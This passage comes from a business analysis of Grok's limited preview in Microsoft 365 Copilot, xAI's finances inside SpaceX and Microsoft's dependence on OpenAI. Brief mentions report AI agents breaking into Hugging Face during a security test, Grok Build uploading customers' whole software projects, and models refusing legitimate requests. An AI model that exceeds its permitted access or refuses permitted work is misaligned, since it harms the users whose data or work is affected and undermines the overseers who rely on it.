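The answer is less clear if the whole chain shares one American account. The rule refers to customers in Europe, which could mean the organisation that signed the contract or the employee using Copilot. Quickenden suggested that organisations with accounts in several regions might see Grok in some of them.

The Frankfurt colleague can still use GPT, and he can use Claude if his administrator allows it. On 5 November Microsoft announced that it was bringing the Claude models in Copilot into the EU Data Boundary, which does not cover Grok.

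The reports of the announcement give no reason for excluding Europe. Data location is an obvious possible reason, but it doesn't fully explain the decision. Claude was outside the EU Data Boundary for most of 2026, and Microsoft still let European administrators turn it on if they accepted that, but it didn't give them the same choice with Grok. The European investigations into Grok and X may have made Microsoft more cautious, or it may have wanted to keep an early test small.

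### Whether Auto could choose Grok

Most Office users leave the model picker on Auto, so Grok's importance in Copilot depends largely on whether Auto can select it. Microsoft does not seem to have clarified this publicly. According to Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*, once an administrator has enabled Grok, users can let Copilot pick the best model for a task or choose GPT, Claude or Grok themselves. This could mean that Auto picks from all three suppliers' models, or only that Auto appears on the same menu as Grok.

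Windows Central reports that using Grok as a subprocessor gives Copilot redundancy if another supplier has an outage. This is another hint that Copilot can switch to Grok automatically, because redundancy is much less useful if the Chicago analyst has to notice that Claude isn't responding and select Grok by hand. But the outlet did not quote Microsoft on this point, and Microsoft may not have built automatic switching for Grok.

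Auto may not have sent much work to Grok during the preview. Microsoft had just begun to collect feedback on Grok, but had used GPT in the same apps for years. It also had cheaper choices for simple requests, including its own model in Excel. But a preview is a good time to test a router with a new model, and the administrator's consent would allow it.

An analyst who wants to evaluate Grok should select it by name, because an answer under Auto may have come from GPT. An administrator who wants to keep certain data away from xAI should leave Grok off for the users who handle that data, because telling them not to select it may not be enough.

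### Microsoft's reasons and the reactions

According to Windows Central, Microsoft described Grok as part of a "multi-model strategy" that offers customers "leading AI models while maintaining the trusted Copilot experience". The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026) also gave wider model choice as the purpose. Quintet reported that Microsoft wanted feedback from the preview, and Shintaku wrote that the company intended to offer Grok more widely as it learned how customers used it.

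These are reasons for having another supplier, and they would apply to almost any good model. None of them is a task that Grok does better than GPT or Claude. Windows Central credited Grok with strength in multi-step logic and maths but gave no test results from Office. But when Microsoft decided to pay for Claude a year earlier, its executives had seen demonstrations in which Claude did better at specific work in Excel and PowerPoint.

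Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot*, reported the day after the announcement that Musk was pleased. Four months earlier, Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and promised to appeal, but the dispute evidently didn't stop either side from doing business.

Christian Buckley, who writes about Microsoft's workplace software, made the fullest case on both sides in buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026). He argued that Grok's arrival in Office had turned a debate among fans on X into "an admin decision". He considered Grok fast and aggressively priced, but thought it carried more "trust baggage" than any other leading model he could think of.

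Buckley was referring to Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025 and the sexualised images that followed, which had led Indonesia and Malaysia to block it. He also objected to Grok's use of posts on X as a source. Live access to X makes Grok good at following breaking news, but it exposes the model to rumours, satire and spam as well. He considered Claude the safer default for businesses, although he noted that Anthropic was struggling to keep up with demand. (He disclosed that he had asked both Claude and Grok Bot to comment on his draft.)

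Some of Buckley's points matter less in Copilot than in xAI's own products. Copilot gathers the material for a request, and Microsoft hasn't announced that Grok can search X from inside Word or Excel. If it can't, users avoid the spam but also lose the feature he found most distinctive. Price also matters less to Copilot customers, who don't normally pay for each word a model reads or writes, so a cheaper model mostly benefits Microsoft.

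Buckley also cited a report that Grok 4.6 had ranked roughly third at launch on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The ranking is good evidence that Grok had become a strong general model, but weaker evidence of how well it works in Office, where it has to follow Microsoft's instructions and produce commands that Excel can carry out.

The usual reply to worries about Grok's behaviour is that Microsoft's own instructions and safeguards govern its answers in Copilot. Windows Central used this argument to assure readers that replies would "still be professional".

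The argument is convincing about tone, because a model firmly instructed to write plain business prose will usually do so, and a filter can catch most of the obvious slurs it might still produce. Instructions are much less effective at preventing a wrong formula or a confident misreading of a contract. Microsoft had disclosed worrying test results for Grok 4.1 Fast in February, but reports of the September release mention no comparable tests, so customers largely had to trust Microsoft about the quality of the safeguards.

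Instructions to a model also cannot change which company makes it. Even if Grok's replies are polite, an employer may object to sending its data to xAI or to being associated with Grok. Microsoft's best answer to this objection is that Grok is off by default.

### Grok in Copilot since September

Grok's position in Copilot seems to have changed little by early December. On 3 December, Microsoft's public list of Copilot announcements had no entry for Grok between April and November. The list included some other features in the Frontier program, such as a legal agent for Word, so preview status alone doesn't explain Grok's absence. But the list also omitted the 12 September announcement, so it is incomplete and can't rule out a later change.

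Buckley's article supports the same conclusion, since in mid-November he still described Grok in Office as a feature for Frontier customers. A general release would have mattered to the administrators he was writing for, and Microsoft would have had good reason to publicise it. Microsoft has not publicly announced a general release, Grok in Copilot Chat, or an end to the European exclusion.

Copilot received new OpenAI and Anthropic models much faster in the same period. Microsoft announced Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol for Copilot on 22 September, ten days after Grok, and added Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November. According to Buckley, xAI released Grok 4.7 in October, and it accepts up to 500,000 tokens in a single request. Microsoft has not announced whether Copilot uses it. The September reports gave no version number for Grok, so Microsoft could have replaced the original model without most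 customers knowing.

Microsoft has also published no figures on how many organisations enabled Grok or how often their employees chose it. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether the release mattered to customers. Data on how many people kept using Grok after a month, and for which tasks, would be more useful than a count of first attempts, because people often try a new model once out of curiosity.

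Twelve weeks is not an unusually long preview. Microsoft took more than three months to move Claude from an optional extra under Anthropic's terms to a model that was on by default for most customers outside Europe, and another ten months to bring it into the EU Data Boundary. If Grok took ten months from the day Microsoft announced xAI as a subprocessor, it would enter the boundary in July 2027. Microsoft could give European customers access sooner, as it did with Claude, by letting their administrators accept processing outside the boundary.

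## What the deal was worth to xAI

Neither Microsoft nor xAI appears to have published a price, a minimum purchase or a revenue share for Grok in Copilot. Shintaku and Windows Central described the preview's conditions without mentioning money. xAI charges other business customers for each token that Grok reads or writes, so Microsoft probably pays that way too. But they could have agreed on a flat fee, or on a discount in return for a guaranteed amount of usage. xAI may even have supplied the preview for very little to get Grok into Office.

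Outsiders can therefore only estimate what the deal is worth, but they can compare their estimates with the accounts of SpaceX, xAI's owner.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, shortly after xAI had raised $20 billion. SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 12 June. By early August they had fallen roughly 50% from their peak, according to Fortune (2026), while investors were worried about how much technology companies were spending.

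SpaceX also agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, for $60 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter. Cursor had already worked with xAI on Grok 4.5, which the two companies introduced in July for programming and "knowledge work". Martin Peers wrote in The Information that SpaceX was late to this market, but the release was a reminder that it was "still trying to build a regular AI business".

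The reminder was necessary because SpaceX had found an easier way to make money from AI. In May it leased Anthropic all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis to train and run Grok. Krietzberg notes in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months earlier. Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, also rent capacity.

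Morningstar's article includes a calculation that Anthropic's payments could cover SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. That seems far too optimistic, because SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI in the second quarter alone, more than a year of Anthropic's payments. The calculation used a building cost that SpaceX had deleted from a draft of its listing document and that probably left out the chips.

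Grok itself was doing much less well. Krietzberg reported that monthly downloads of the app had fallen by more than half from their January peak of 20 million. In a survey of 260,000 Americans, 0.174% (about 450 people) paid for Grok, while 6% paid for ChatGPT. Copilot gave xAI another way to reach users, because employees can try Grok there without installing another app or buying another subscription.

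### The third-quarter results

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion from July to September 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier. The segment, which SpaceX has renamed "Super Intelligence", includes Grok, X, Cursor and the data centres. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and greater use of Grok, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

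The AI segment had operating losses of $2.47 billion in the first quarter and $1.26 billion in the second. SpaceX's other results imply that the segment made a profit in the third. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported operating income of $2.79 billion for the whole company. The satellite-internet business contributed $2.37 billion of that, so rockets and AI together made about $420 million. Subtracting the other segments' results from the company's second-quarter total gives a loss of nearly $600 million for the rocket business. If it lost a similar amount in the third quarter, the AI segment had operating income of about $1 billion.

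SpaceX was still spending far more cash on AI than it earned from it, with AI capital spending of $16.4 billion in the quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue. That spending reduces operating income gradually, because companies spread the cost of buildings and chips over the years they use them. In its quarterly filing, SpaceX (2026) reported $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, so it could afford to continue for some time.

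The filing divides the segment's revenue into advertising and a very broad category called "solutions and infrastructure". The table below combines those two figures with outside estimates for some parts of the segment. The estimate of Cursor's revenue, about $4 billion a year by May, comes from Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch*.

| Source of AI revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Basis |
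|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $538 million | SpaceX's filing |
| Solutions and infrastructure, in total | $7.02 billion | SpaceX's filing |
| — Anthropic's lease | About $3.75 billion | Three full monthly payments |
| — Cursor | Up to about $1 billion | Sacra's estimate, if SpaceX owned it all quarter |
| — Everything else, including Google's lease and Grok | About $2.3 billion or more | What remains |

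Google's lease probably accounts for most of the last row. Sacra put Anthropic's and Google's combined contracts at roughly $26 billion a year, which leaves about $11 billion a year for Google, or $2.75 billion a quarter. That is more than the $2.3 billion in the table, so either Google was not yet paying the full amount or SpaceX owned Cursor for only part of the quarter.

Grok's revenue is easier to see in the second-quarter figures, because Cursor had not yet joined. AI revenue was $2.56 billion, of which SiliconANGLE attributed $1.6 billion to cloud agreements. One customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That comes to about $1.5 billion, or nearly all of the cloud revenue.

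The remaining $960 million came from X and Grok. If advertising brought in about as much as in the third quarter, roughly $400 million was left for Grok, X's subscriptions and everything else the two sell, so Grok's own quarterly revenue was probably below that in mid-2026. It may have grown since. Reuters described SpaceX's AI operation as "a business closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's" (*SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, KSL).

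### What Copilot might bring in

If Microsoft pays by the token, xAI's quarterly revenue from Copilot is:

3 × *N* × *s* × *t* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of people with Copilot, *s* is the share of them who use Grok, *t* is the number of tokens, in millions, that each Grok user consumes per month, and *p* is the price per million tokens. The factor of 3 converts the monthly figure to a quarterly one.

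If Copilot has 20 million users and 5% of them each use 10 million Grok tokens a month at $2 per million, xAI earns $60 million a quarter. That is about 0.8% of the AI segment's revenue, or what Anthropic pays SpaceX for a day and a half of computing.

Two of these assumptions can be checked against published figures. At most about 20 million people were paying for Copilot features in May, so the assumed number of users is reasonable or slightly high. At xAI's list price for Grok 4.6, a request with 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output averages $2.19 per million tokens. Using that price raises the estimate to $66 million.

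But Microsoft may have negotiated a discount, and it may not be using Grok 4.6. At the list price of Grok 4.1 Fast, the small model in Copilot Studio, the same request averages 21 cents per million tokens.

The token figure is a guess. Ten million tokens a month is about 480 requests of that size, or 22 every working day, and few people ask Copilot to tidy a paragraph that often. But a longer job uses far more tokens, because Copilot may call the model ten times and send much of the same workbook each time. Someone who gave Grok two such jobs a day would use 10 million tokens in a month.

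The table below shows how the answer changes under different assumptions. In the preview case, one Copilot user in 200 uses Grok and sends it five ordinary requests each working day. In the last case, Microsoft has made Grok generally available and a fifth of users rely on it.

| Case | Share using Grok | Tokens per user each month | Price per million | xAI's revenue per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
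| First estimate | 5% | 10 million | $2.00 | $60 million |
| Grok 4.6 at list price | 5% | 10 million | $2.19 | $66 million |
| Grok 4.1 Fast at list price | 5% | 10 million | $0.21 | $6 million |
| Narrow preview | 0.5% | 2.3 million | $2.19 | $1.5 million |
| Popular general release | 20% | 10 million | $2.19 | $263 million |

Doubling any one of the assumptions doubles the result, so the most important is the one that could be furthest wrong. The number of Copilot users is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two, but the price could be wrong by a factor of ten, and perhaps the number of tokens could be too. The assumed share of people using Grok differs by a factor of 40 between the preview and the popular release, and even the 0.5% assumed for the preview may be too high, because only testers can use the feature and administrators have to turn it on.

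If Auto sent one Copilot request in twenty to Grok, almost everyone would be a Grok user, but each would send it very few tokens. xAI's income is determined by *s* times *t*, which is the average use of Grok across all Copilot users. Microsoft controls much of that average, because it decides whether Auto can choose Grok and when the preview ends.

By October, Microsoft was on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Claude in Copilot, or about $500 million a quarter. For xAI to earn $60 million a quarter, Microsoft would have to spend 12% as much on Grok as on Claude, which is very unlikely during the preview. A few million dollars a quarter, or less, is much more plausible.

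The $60 million is larger relative to Grok's own business than to the whole AI segment. It would add about 15% to the roughly $400 million that Grok and X's other products were bringing in each quarter, so a successful general release could matter a lot to xAI even though it would make little difference to SpaceX's shareholders.

xAI has to pay to run the model, so its profit from the deal is less than its revenue. SpaceX also can't rent out the chips that answer Copilot's requests, which is a real cost when Anthropic is willing to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing. That cost would be smaller if xAI had spare machines at the hours when office workers need them.

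### Access to employers

xAI's better reason for the deal is probably that it puts Grok in front of large employers. The 2025 newsletter article *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* similarly described Foundry as giving xAI "direct access to Microsoft's enterprise customers". Foundry's customers are developers, who choose a model deliberately and know which company made it. Copilot reaches many more people but gives xAI less direct access to them.

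xAI already had a direct route into Office. It released its own add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint on 19 June, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. They open a panel beside the document, and in Word the user can have Grok bring in current information from X and the web. The purpose wasn't obvious to everyone, to judge by the title of Hale (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*.

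Suppose an accountant finds Grok unusually good at reconciling invoices. If she uses xAI's add-in, xAI can see that she keeps returning and can try to sell her employer a subscription. But if she uses Copilot, her employer is Microsoft's customer, and her satisfaction is at least as likely to help Microsoft renew the Copilot contract as to help xAI sell anything. She might later ask for Grok by name, but only if she knows that Copilot was using it.

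The deal could still make xAI's own sales easier. Companies usually have their security and legal staff examine a new AI supplier, and xAI can now tell them that Microsoft accepted it as a subprocessor. DoNews' *微软在Microsoft 365 Copilot中引入xAI Grok模型* (2026) reported that Microsoft had completed a security and responsible-AI review of Grok. This is weak evidence, since DoNews labels the brief as AI-generated and the brief gives no results from the review. But Microsoft is unlikely to have let xAI handle customers' data without some review.

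A careful buyer would also notice that Microsoft released Grok cautiously even after reviewing it. The review would mainly concern Grok inside Copilot, with Microsoft's safeguards around it, so an employer that bought Grok directly would have to examine xAI's own software separately. Only two months earlier, xAI's Grok Build had uploaded customers' entire software projects.

xAI may gain something from learning how Grok performs at office work, but the preview's feedback goes to Microsoft first. xAI receives the requests, yet Microsoft's rules for subprocessors presumably stop it from training on them. It also can't easily see whether the accountant kept Grok's formula or deleted it, because that happens in Excel. Microsoft could pass on error rates or examples with the customer's details removed, if it wanted to help xAI improve.

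Cursor is a much better source of such lessons. SpaceX owns both the product and the model, so it can see which suggestions programmers accept when their privacy settings allow it. The known Copilot arrangement doesn't give xAI similar data on office workers.

The announcement itself may have some value to xAI. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX didn't disclose how much of its AI revenue came from such businesses. Its known tenants are other AI developers. Copilot would let xAI point to work for insurers, retailers and manufacturers, although Microsoft would pay for that work.

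How much xAI gains depends on what Microsoft does next. A wider release depends on how customers use the preview, but the preview's restrictions keep use low, which gives Microsoft little reason to hurry. Microsoft can also drop Grok without disrupting most customers, because they can choose GPT or Claude from the same menu.

### The rule against helping competitors

In August 2026, the month before Grok arrived in Copilot, xAI adopted a rule against using Grok to help competitors. AI companies commonly forbid distillation, which means training a rival model on their models' answers. A ban on "helping" competitors could also cover ordinary work, such as writing a sales plan for another AI company.

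Such a rule is hard to apply to Microsoft, which trains its own MAI models and owns about 27% of OpenAI. One of the MAI models already answers requests in Excel. If the rule applied to Microsoft in its broadest sense, Grok could hardly be in Copilot, because any improvement to Copilot helps a competitor. xAI must have given Microsoft permission to offer Grok in Copilot, but it is unclear how far that permission extends.

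Microsoft could, for example, compare Grok's answers with those of its own Excel model to decide which requests Auto should send to each. That would probably count as running Copilot, even if Auto then sent Grok fewer requests. Training the Excel model on Grok's best answers, a form of distillation, would be much harder to defend. Microsoft AI avoided distillation when it trained MAI-Thinking-1, so it may not want to do this, but that was its own choice about one model, not a promise to xAI.

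The rule's effect on Copilot's customers is also uncertain. Suppose a small company that is building a chatbot asks Grok to analyse its costs in Excel. If the company uses xAI's add-in, it presumably has to follow xAI's rules, and the analysis might break them. If it uses Grok through Copilot, Microsoft's terms apply, and xAI's rule would bind the company only if those terms included it. Such a company should ask Microsoft before relying on Grok, or choose another model from the menu.

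## How far Microsoft still relied on OpenAI by December 2026

Microsoft can depend on OpenAI for Copilot's answers, for revenue and for technology that would be hard to replace. These forms of dependence didn't rise and fall together in the autumn of 2026. Copilot gained new models from several suppliers, while OpenAI's business with Microsoft grew to $10 billion in a single quarter.

### Copilot's models from September to December

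GPT-5.6 became Copilot's preferred model in July. Microsoft then added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and GPT-6 Sol on 22 September. Microsoft did not name a new preferred model in the headlines on its roadmap page, so it is unclear whether either replaced GPT-5.6 in that role.

The Auto setting probably matters more than the label, because most Office users leave it on. According to Parekh, agent mode has become the default in Office and now relies more on OpenAI's models. Long tasks in agent mode can require many calls to a model, so GPT may do more of Copilot's work than its place on the menu suggests.

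Microsoft doesn't appear to publish the share of Copilot requests that each supplier handles, but its payments to Anthropic give a rough idea of how many Claude handles. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million paid Copilot seats (licences for individual employees), at least 50% more than in May. Microsoft is on course to pay Anthropic $2 billion a year, or about $67 for each of 30 million seats. If a typical Claude request cost Microsoft 10 cents, an invented figure, that would buy nearly three requests per seat every working day.

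Claude therefore seems to do a good deal of Copilot's work. But outsiders can't turn the payments into a percentage without knowing how many requests GPT and the MAI models answer. (The larger number of seats also raises the first estimate of Grok's possible revenue from Copilot, from $60 million a quarter to $90 million.)

Lamanna, the head of Office, tells his staff that Microsoft should be "the Costco of AI". Parekh quoted him in October as saying, "We're going to drive all these prices down, so everyone can enjoy it." Costco, an American warehouse chain known for low prices, sells its own cheap brand beside other companies' products, much as Copilot mixes MAI models with GPT and Claude. Lamanna's aim of lowering prices also favours OpenAI for now, because GPT on Azure carries no licence fee.

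Anthropic nevertheless made the most visible gains after September. On 5 November Microsoft announced that it was bringing Copilot's Claude models into the EU Data Boundary, which should remove one of GPT's advantages with European customers. On 11 November Microsoft added Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot, two days after Anthropic introduced it.

Between late April and mid-November, Microsoft announced new OpenAI models on its roadmap page on five dates and new Anthropic models on six. The page is incomplete, since it omits Grok's release, but it suggests that Microsoft treats OpenAI and Anthropic almost equally when it adds models.

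At Ignite, its conference for business customers, Microsoft focused on the software around the models. The roadmap page lists three announcements for 17 November: Autopilot, an always-on agent that takes over some of an employee's work; additions to Cowork; and Agent 365 Business Analytics, which shows what a company spends on AI and what it gets in return. None of the three headlines mentions a model supplier.

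### OpenAI in Microsoft's accounts

OpenAI is one of Microsoft's largest customers as well as its supplier. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licences and Surface computers each brought in less.

OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion, or about 7%, of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. That share was therefore about 1.5 times as large in the quarter when Grok arrived as over the previous year.

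The money covers cloud computing, the cost of building models and the revenue share. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported that OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion of it at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. That is about 66 days' worth of sales, which isn't unusual between large companies, but it is a lot to be owed by one customer with a history of heavy losses.

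Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.17 billion in the September quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Even if all of OpenAI's $10 billion counted as Azure revenue, OpenAI would account for about 30% of the total. The true percentage may be lower, because the $10 billion includes the revenue share, which Microsoft may record elsewhere.

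OpenAI has a larger share of Microsoft's contracted backlog, which is revenue that customers have committed to but Microsoft has not yet earned. Microsoft's October earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, put the backlog at $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year. The release's main figures did not include OpenAI's share, which Windows Central's *Microsoft's early bet on OpenAI is weighing heavily on Azure* reported as 45% in the January results.

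Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* gives a backlog of $368 billion for June 2025. Hood, the finance chief, said on the July 2026 call that, excluding OpenAI, the backlog had grown 25% since then. Other customers therefore accounted for at most 1.25 × $368 billion, or $460 billion, of the $678 billion backlog in June 2026, and OpenAI for at least $218 billion.

That leaves at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. OpenAI's actual share was probably higher, because the 2025 figure already included some OpenAI orders. But it was probably below January's 45%, since Hood also said all the backlog's growth between March and June came from customers other than frontier model companies.

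OpenAI had much less effect on profit. Microsoft's stake contributed $207 million of the company's $36.6 billion net income in the September quarter, after reducing net income by $3.1 billion a year earlier. This change raised the growth in reported net income to 32%, from 18% without the stake. The gain doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI made money, because under this accounting method an investor can also record a gain when the company it invested in sells new shares at a high price.

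| Measure | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from OpenAI | $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total | July to September 2026 |
| OpenAI's share of Azure revenue | Undisclosed; at most about 30% | July to September 2026 |
| OpenAI's share of the backlog | At least about 32%, by calculation | End of June 2026 |
| Money OpenAI owed Microsoft | $7.2 billion | End of September 2026 |
| Effect of the stake on net income | Gain of $207 million | July to September 2026 |
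| Announced value of the stake | About $135 billion | October 2025 |

Adding Grok to Copilot does almost nothing to change these figures, which depend on how much computing OpenAI buys and how well its business does. To rely less on OpenAI's money, Microsoft needs its other customers to grow faster than OpenAI, but in the September quarter they almost certainly grew more slowly.

Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, argues that Microsoft would have empty data centres if OpenAI stumbled. According to The Next Web, he pointed out that Microsoft had spent more than $260 billion on capital projects since 2022. Hood told investors in July that demand for computing exceeded supply in "a relatively extreme moment" and that many kinds of customers could use Microsoft's machines.

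While the shortage lasts, other customers would probably take much of the capacity that OpenAI gave up. But OpenAI is most likely to cut its orders when demand for AI is weak everywhere, and Microsoft would then struggle to find replacement customers.

### The dispute over disclosure

Microsoft first published its yearly revenue from OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after investors pressed for it. According to The Next Web, Microsoft has disclosed the size of its whole AI business only twice, so outsiders have to estimate how much of it comes from OpenAI.

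Bloomberg assumed that Microsoft's AI business had kept growing at 123% a year, the rate the company reported in March. On that assumption, the business brought in about $34 billion in the year to June, and about 70% of that came from OpenAI. If the business brought in $40 billion, OpenAI's share would be 60%.

Microsoft may also count some of OpenAI's payments as ordinary cloud revenue. On the July call, Nadella listed OpenAI among the customers using Cobalt, Microsoft's general-purpose processors. If Microsoft leaves OpenAI's payments for these processors out of its AI figures, Bloomberg's estimate is too high.

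Critics also want to know how profitable the OpenAI business is. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, objected that Microsoft does not tell investors its margin on revenue from OpenAI. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, asked how much of that revenue came from services sold to OpenAI and how much was a benefit of Microsoft's investment. He indicated in The Next Web that more revenue from services would reassure him.

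Microsoft's profit on the $10 billion could vary widely, depending on how much of it was revenue share and what margin Microsoft earned on computing. Suppose $8 billion paid for computing at a 30% margin and the other $2 billion was revenue share, which costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect. Microsoft would have made $4.4 billion. If the whole sum paid for computing at a 10% margin, it would have made $1 billion. These margins are invented. The revenue share is probably more profitable than computing, but it ends when OpenAI reaches the cap.

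Microsoft does not seem to have answered these criticisms directly. Its closest reply was Hood's statement in July that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies. That agrees with the filing, because $24.1 billion is about 11% of the $214 billion total. But the critics were asking about AI, and Hood's figure covers the whole cloud business, including a lot of ordinary storage and software. By the September quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion equaled about 16% of Microsoft's cloud revenue.

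Investors can also learn very little about Copilot from these figures. Microsoft publishes the number of seats and says customers are happier with the product, but investors would need the number of requests and the cost per supplier to judge whether Copilot itself had become less dependent on OpenAI.

### Copilot without OpenAI

If OpenAI's own servers failed for a day, GPT on Azure could keep answering Copilot's requests. Features that reached GPT through OpenAI's API would have to stop or use another model. If OpenAI went out of business, Microsoft could probably keep running the GPT models it already had, but would need better ones from Anthropic, xAI or its own researchers.

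The table below covers a more extreme case, in which Copilot lost GPT completely. It combines Microsoft's announcements about each feature with some guesses about the result.

| Part of Copilot | Possible replacement for GPT | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Claude, and an MAI model for common Excel tasks | Would work, at a higher cost |
| Cowork | Claude, its model at launch | Would work |
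| Critique in Researcher | Claude, for the draft as well as the review | Would lose the check by another company's model |
| Model Council in Researcher | Grok or an MAI model, after testing | Would have only one report until then |
| Pictures in PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5 | Would work, probably cheaply |
| Copilot for US government customers | Claude, if it has obtained the certification it lacked in January | Could lose its main model |

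Nadella said in July that Microsoft's picture model, MAI-Image-2.5, had cut the cost of AI chips for some work in PowerPoint by up to 84%. Microsoft's models are much less ready to replace GPT on long, difficult tasks, for which Copilot still uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

Microsoft could afford to double its purchases from Anthropic, which would cost another $2 billion a year, or about 1% of operating income at the September quarter's rate. Finding enough computing capacity would be harder. In May, Microsoft had made Claude's wider availability in Europe depend on what Anthropic could supply, and if Copilot no longer had GPT, Anthropic would suddenly have to serve many more of Copilot's 30 million users. Microsoft could offer Anthropic the Azure machines that had been running GPT, but Anthropic would need time to set them up.

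Copilot could therefore survive the loss of GPT much better than in 2023, when OpenAI was its only outside supplier of models. Many customers would probably still notice slower replies or usage limits, and some features would need rebuilding.

### OpenAI as a competitor

OpenAI has been reducing its dependence on Microsoft. Since April it has been free to sell all its products through other clouds, including Amazon's. Even so, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter was well above the previous year's quarterly average of about $6 billion.

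OpenAI also competes with Copilot. Since 2023 it has sold ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of its chatbot for employers that can summarise documents and analyse spreadsheets. An employer may reasonably ask why it should pay Microsoft for an assistant that uses GPT when it can buy one from GPT's maker. Microsoft's main answer is that Copilot works inside Word and Excel and already follows the employer's permissions.

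Microsoft still earns something when a customer replaces Copilot with an OpenAI product, at least until OpenAI reaches the cap. Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff drops Copilot and pays OpenAI a hypothetical $20 per person a month instead. OpenAI collects $240,000 a year and, at the reported rate of 20%, owes Microsoft $48,000 of it. OpenAI may also buy the computing from Azure. Nadella said in July that ChatGPT also uses Web IQ, a Microsoft service that gives AI agents information from the web.

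Grok's arrival in Copilot probably cost OpenAI very little. When a user chooses Grok instead of GPT on Azure, OpenAI loses no licence fee, because Microsoft wasn't paying one. OpenAI might lose some income if the request would otherwise have gone through its API. But it evidently values its place in Copilot, since it published its own announcement when GPT-5.6 became the preferred model.

### Grok as real diversification

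On the July call, six weeks before Grok arrived, Nadella argued for using several suppliers. He said Microsoft was separating the harness, memory and context from any one family of models, which would reduce costs and provide "business continuity and resilience because every model is substitutable".

Nadella gave the example of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test that month. He concluded that "you can't depend on any one model", because a company might need other models to repair the damage one had caused, and any single model might refuse to help. By this argument, Grok is useful partly because it differs from GPT and Claude. It might answer a legitimate request that both of them refused, or keep working when the computers running them failed.

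Gao (2026) argued in *Behind Microsoft's AI strategy to sharpen platform edge* that offering many models could make Microsoft less dependent on any one AI leader. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* linked Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI to its new enthusiasm for open-weight models, which other companies can download and run themselves.

Microsoft showed that it can change models in Copilot when it did so in May and again in July, but by then it had long experience with both suppliers' models there. If GPT and Claude failed now, very few customers could switch to Grok, because it is still in limited preview and off by default.

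Grok and Claude also both depend on SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents a whole data centre to Anthropic. A serious problem at SpaceX could therefore affect both suppliers. Grok could eventually make Copilot more resilient, but by December Microsoft had got most of that benefit from using GPT and Claude together.

### Grok as a bargaining tool

Grok could save Microsoft money even if almost nobody used it. To get a discount on Claude, Microsoft would only have to convince Anthropic that it might move some of Claude's work to xAI. A 5% discount would be worth about $100 million a year, while the Grok preview probably costs Microsoft a few million dollars a quarter at most.

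This explanation is doubtful because Microsoft already had a better alternative to Claude in GPT. In August, The Next Web reported on a memo in which Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot. He wrote that moving work to OpenAI's models "helps us get greater value from our token investment".

Grok gives Microsoft even less power over OpenAI's price, at least on Azure, where there is no licence fee to reduce. Anthropic was struggling to meet demand, so it had little reason to offer discounts.

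Grok was not especially cheap by the autumn. According to a late October headline on dasTECHNO's site, the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had halved to $1 and $5. If those are the usual rates per million tokens of input and output, the model costs less than Grok 4.6, at $2 and $6. Grok may still be useful in a negotiation, particularly if GPT falls behind again, but it seems unlikely to be Microsoft's main source of bargaining power.

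### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Another view is that Microsoft has exchanged its dependence on OpenAI for dependence on Anthropic. Cowork and the AI tools in SharePoint used only Claude in June, and Microsoft now pays Anthropic billions of dollars a year.

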